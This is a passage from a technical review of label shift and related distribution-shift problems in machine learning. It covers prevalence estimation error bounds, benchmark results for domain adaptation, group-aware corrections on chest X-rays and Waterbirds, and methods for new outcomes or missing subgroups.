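The cost is that the target's frequencies are no longer identifiable. With a yes-or-no test, the loss is easy to calculate. If the sensitivity and specificity in the target each differ from the source's by at most ε, the error in Rogan and Gladen's estimate, apart from sampling error, is at most

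ε / J,

where J is sensitivity + specificity - 1. With a J of 0.7 and an ε of 5 percentage points, the estimate could be wrong by up to 7 points. With a J of 0.1, it could be wrong by up to 50. An accurate classifier therefore reduces the harm from a violation as well as the sampling error. However, the researcher has to choose ε, and *RLSbench* acknowledges that a small ε is hard to verify with a finite sample.

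The benchmark has 14 data sets, which include photographs, satellite images, tumour slides, online comments and hospital records. Each contains several subsets, such as hospitals or years, and cases with the same outcome differ somewhat between subsets. The researchers formed 56 pairs of source and target from these subsets, then varied the outcome frequencies in the targets to create 560 pairs.

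Researchers tested 13 domain adaptation methods, which use unlabelled cases from the target population to adjust a model to differences in how those cases look. The methods often helped when the outcome frequencies had changed little, but when the frequencies had changed severely, almost all of them did worse than a model trained only on the source population.

A two-step remedy made most of the methods useful again:

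1. Before each pass through the data, resample the source so that every outcome is equally common. Do the same for the target, using the model's current predictions in place of the unknown outcomes.
2. After training, estimate the target's outcome frequencies and use them to adjust the predicted probabilities.

When class frequencies shifted a lot, the remedy often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points. When they had not changed, it changed accuracy by less than half a point. The second step still helped, even though it uses estimators such as RLLS, whose guarantees don't apply here because the label shift assumption is false. For images, these estimators worked better after domain adaptation had adjusted the classifier to the appearance of the target images.

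No method was best for all kinds of data. For text, the best choice was to skip domain adaptation and only adjust the probabilities. Researchers without target outcomes also have to use accuracy in the source to decide when to stop training. Doing so lowered accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data, compared with using accuracy in the target.

### When a hidden group changes with the outcome

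The label shift assumption can fail because the outcome groups contain a different mix of people in each population. Suppose a test detects a disease in 60% of young patients and 90% of old ones, and gives false positives for 5% of healthy young people and 15% of healthy old people. In the source population, half of the sick and half of the healthy are old, so the overall sensitivity is 75% and the false positive rate is 10%. In the target population, 90% of people are old, and the prevalence is 10% among the young and 20% among the old, or 19% overall. About 28% of the target population tests positive. With the source's sensitivity and false positive rate, Rogan and Gladen's formula estimates the prevalence at about 28% too, far above the true 19%.

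The formula works within each age group. In the target, 10.5% of the young test positive, which gives (0.105 - 0.05)/0.55 = 10%. Among the old, 30% do, which gives (0.30 - 0.15)/0.75 = 20%. If z is the group, the weaker assumption is

q(x | y, z) = p(x | y, z).

The outcomes and the groups may now change in frequency, and so may the relation between them. But someone must identify the relevant groups and record them in the source.

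In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) use this assumption when the target's groups are unrecorded. They treat each combination of outcome and group as a separate outcome. In their study of chest X-rays, the outcome is pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and the group is the patient's sex, so there are four combinations. They train a model to predict the combination, calibrate it with BCTS and use EM to estimate how common each combination is in the target. They then update each patient's probabilities and add the two for the combinations that include effusion to get the patient's probability of effusion.

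Sex matters here because a model can recognise it more easily than effusion; a simple model had an AUC of 0.973 for sex and 0.861 for effusion. Sun and colleagues trained their models on data where sex and effusion were strongly related, then tested them on 21 targets where the relation ranged from strong in one direction to strong in the other. The uncorrected model got steadily worse as the relation moved away from the source's. Models designed to ignore sex performed about equally well on every target. The corrected model matched them when sex and effusion were unrelated and did better otherwise, because sex is useful evidence once the model has estimated how common effusion is among men and women.

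The correction doesn't always help. On Waterbirds, a set of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, it raised average accuracy from 93.2% to 95.2%. On a set of online comments, its accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 88.0% for ordinary training. Group labels can also be expensive to collect, although the method may not need all of them. When about 94% of the group labels were missing from the training data, accuracy barely changed on Waterbirds but fell to 80.4% on the comments. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some uses of a trait such as sex may be forbidden even if they improve predictions.

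Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, consider an outcome with two values and groups that researchers have recorded in both populations. The group variables, x₁, can include continuous ones such as age. Cheng and colleagues assume that the density ratio has the form

q(x₁, y) / p(x₁, y) = exp(α_y + β_y x₁).

If both β's are zero, this is ordinary label shift. Otherwise, the correction to the log odds is α₁ - α₀ + (β₁ - β₀)x₁, so it can differ between a young patient and an old one. With a single yes-or-no group variable, the formula can represent any change in the frequencies of the four combinations of group and outcome. With age or several variables, it can't represent every change, so it may be wrong. The other covariates must also help predict the outcome among people with the same x₁, for enough different values of x₁. Otherwise we can't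 tell from the data how the outcome frequencies have changed within the groups.

Cheng and colleagues also used Waterbirds. In the source, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the target, each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds. The last column of the table gives results for a model fitted to the target's actual outcomes.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected | Oracle |
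|---|---|---|---|
| Share of waterbirds, with 95% interval | 31.6% [28.5%, 33.0%] | 24.1% [21.7%, 25.4%] | 22.2% [21.3%, 23.1%] |
| Accuracy | 73.8% | 90.7% | 93.6% |
| Estimated AUC | 0.932 | 0.897 | 0.945 |
| Actual AUC | 0.786 | 0.930 | 0.963 |

The uncorrected interval misses the true share of 22.2%, and the uncorrected analysis makes the model look much better than it is, with an estimated AUC of 0.932 instead of 0.786. In simulations with 500 cases from each population, uncorrected 95% intervals for the outcome's frequency contained the true value only 1.2% of the time, while corrected intervals contained it 93.8% of the time. With 2,000 cases from each, the figures were 0% and 95.2%. Because Cheng and colleagues did not include an ordinary label shift correction, these comparisons show the harm of ignoring the shift altogether but not how much better their method is than that correction.

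### When the source lacks an outcome

The methods above all need source cases of every outcome, so they can't handle a new disease. In *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) allow one new outcome in the target and assume that cases with the known outcomes look the same as in the source.

This is not enough to determine how common the new disease is, because nobody knows how often it causes each symptom. Suppose everyone in the source has disease A, which causes a rash in 40% of patients, and 30% of the target has a rash. If the new disease never causes a rash, 75% of the target has A. If the new disease causes a rash in 20% of patients, 50% of the target has A.

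Garg and colleagues prove that the frequencies are identifiable under either of two conditions. The first is that each known outcome has some covariate values that occur with no other outcome, including the new one. The second is that cases of the new outcome share no covariate values with source cases, and the known outcomes have linearly independent covariate distributions. Researchers can't fully check either condition without identified cases of the new outcome.

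The PULSE method relies on the first condition. Suppose a classifier gives a "cat" score above 0.99 to 30% of the source's cat photographs and to no photographs of anything else. If 3% of the target's photographs score above 0.99, about 10% of the target must be cats. PULSE uses this idea to estimate the relative frequencies of the known outcomes, and resamples the source to match them. It then trains a second classifier to separate the new outcome from the known ones, and estimates how common the new outcome is.

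Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on seven data sets. They removed some classes from the data to create a new outcome. The table shows four of the data sets.

| Data set | Accuracy of source model | Accuracy of PULSE | Error in the new outcome's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.1% | 86.1% | 0.8 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.6% | 63.4% | 7.8 points |
| BreakHis (tumour images) | 70.0% | 79.1% | 5.4 points |
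| DermNet (skin diseases) | 41.4% | 48.9% | 4.3 points |

The source model gets every case of the new outcome wrong because it can only predict the known ones. PULSE had the highest accuracy on all seven data sets, although a simpler method estimated the new outcome's share more accurately on CIFAR-100. The data sets were built to satisfy label shift among the known outcomes, so the errors could be larger with real data.

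### When the source lacks a subgroup

The source may contain every outcome overall but lack one in a particular group. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, Ying, Jin and colleagues (2026) study a version of the Waterbirds dataset whose source has no photographs of waterbirds on water. The target includes such photographs, but there the researchers know only each photograph's background, not the type of bird.

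An ordinary label shift correction fails here because every waterbird in the source photographs is on land. A model trained on them can learn to classify any bird on water as a landbird. The correction only adjusts for how common each kind of bird is, so it does not remove that mistake.

Ying and colleagues assume that photographs with the same kind of bird and background look the same in both populations. All the source's photographs with water are of landbirds, so they show what landbirds on water look like. Any of the target's photographs with water that landbirds don't account for must be of waterbirds. Suppose one type of picture makes up 2% of the source's photographs with water and 4% of the target's. If landbirds account for 60% of the target's photographs with water, then landbird pictures of this type make up 0.6 × 2% = 1.2% of them. The chance that a picture of this type shows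 a landbird is therefore 1.2%/4% = 30%, and the chance that it shows a waterbird is 70%.

The 60% must also be estimated from the data, which requires the further assumption that some pictures of landbirds on water look unlike any picture of a waterbird on water. The frequency of those pictures in the target then shows how many landbirds there are. Larger problems require more such assumptions. With three outcomes and two backgrounds, Ying and colleagues need three, even if only one subgroup is missing.

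In most of the experiments, the method was more accurate than either ignoring the shift or applying an ordinary label shift correction. It could be less accurate than both when one of the two groups of birds on land was very small in the source or the target, because the problem then resembled one with several missing subgroups.

Ying and colleagues argue that their main assumption is reasonable for two hospitals, because a disease should look the same in patients of the same age group or gender wherever they are treated. But Roschewitz and colleagues' experiments included images from different scanners, which can make the same disease look different. The hospital would then have to record the scanner as another group, and have enough cases of each disease from each scanner to learn how the disease looks on it.
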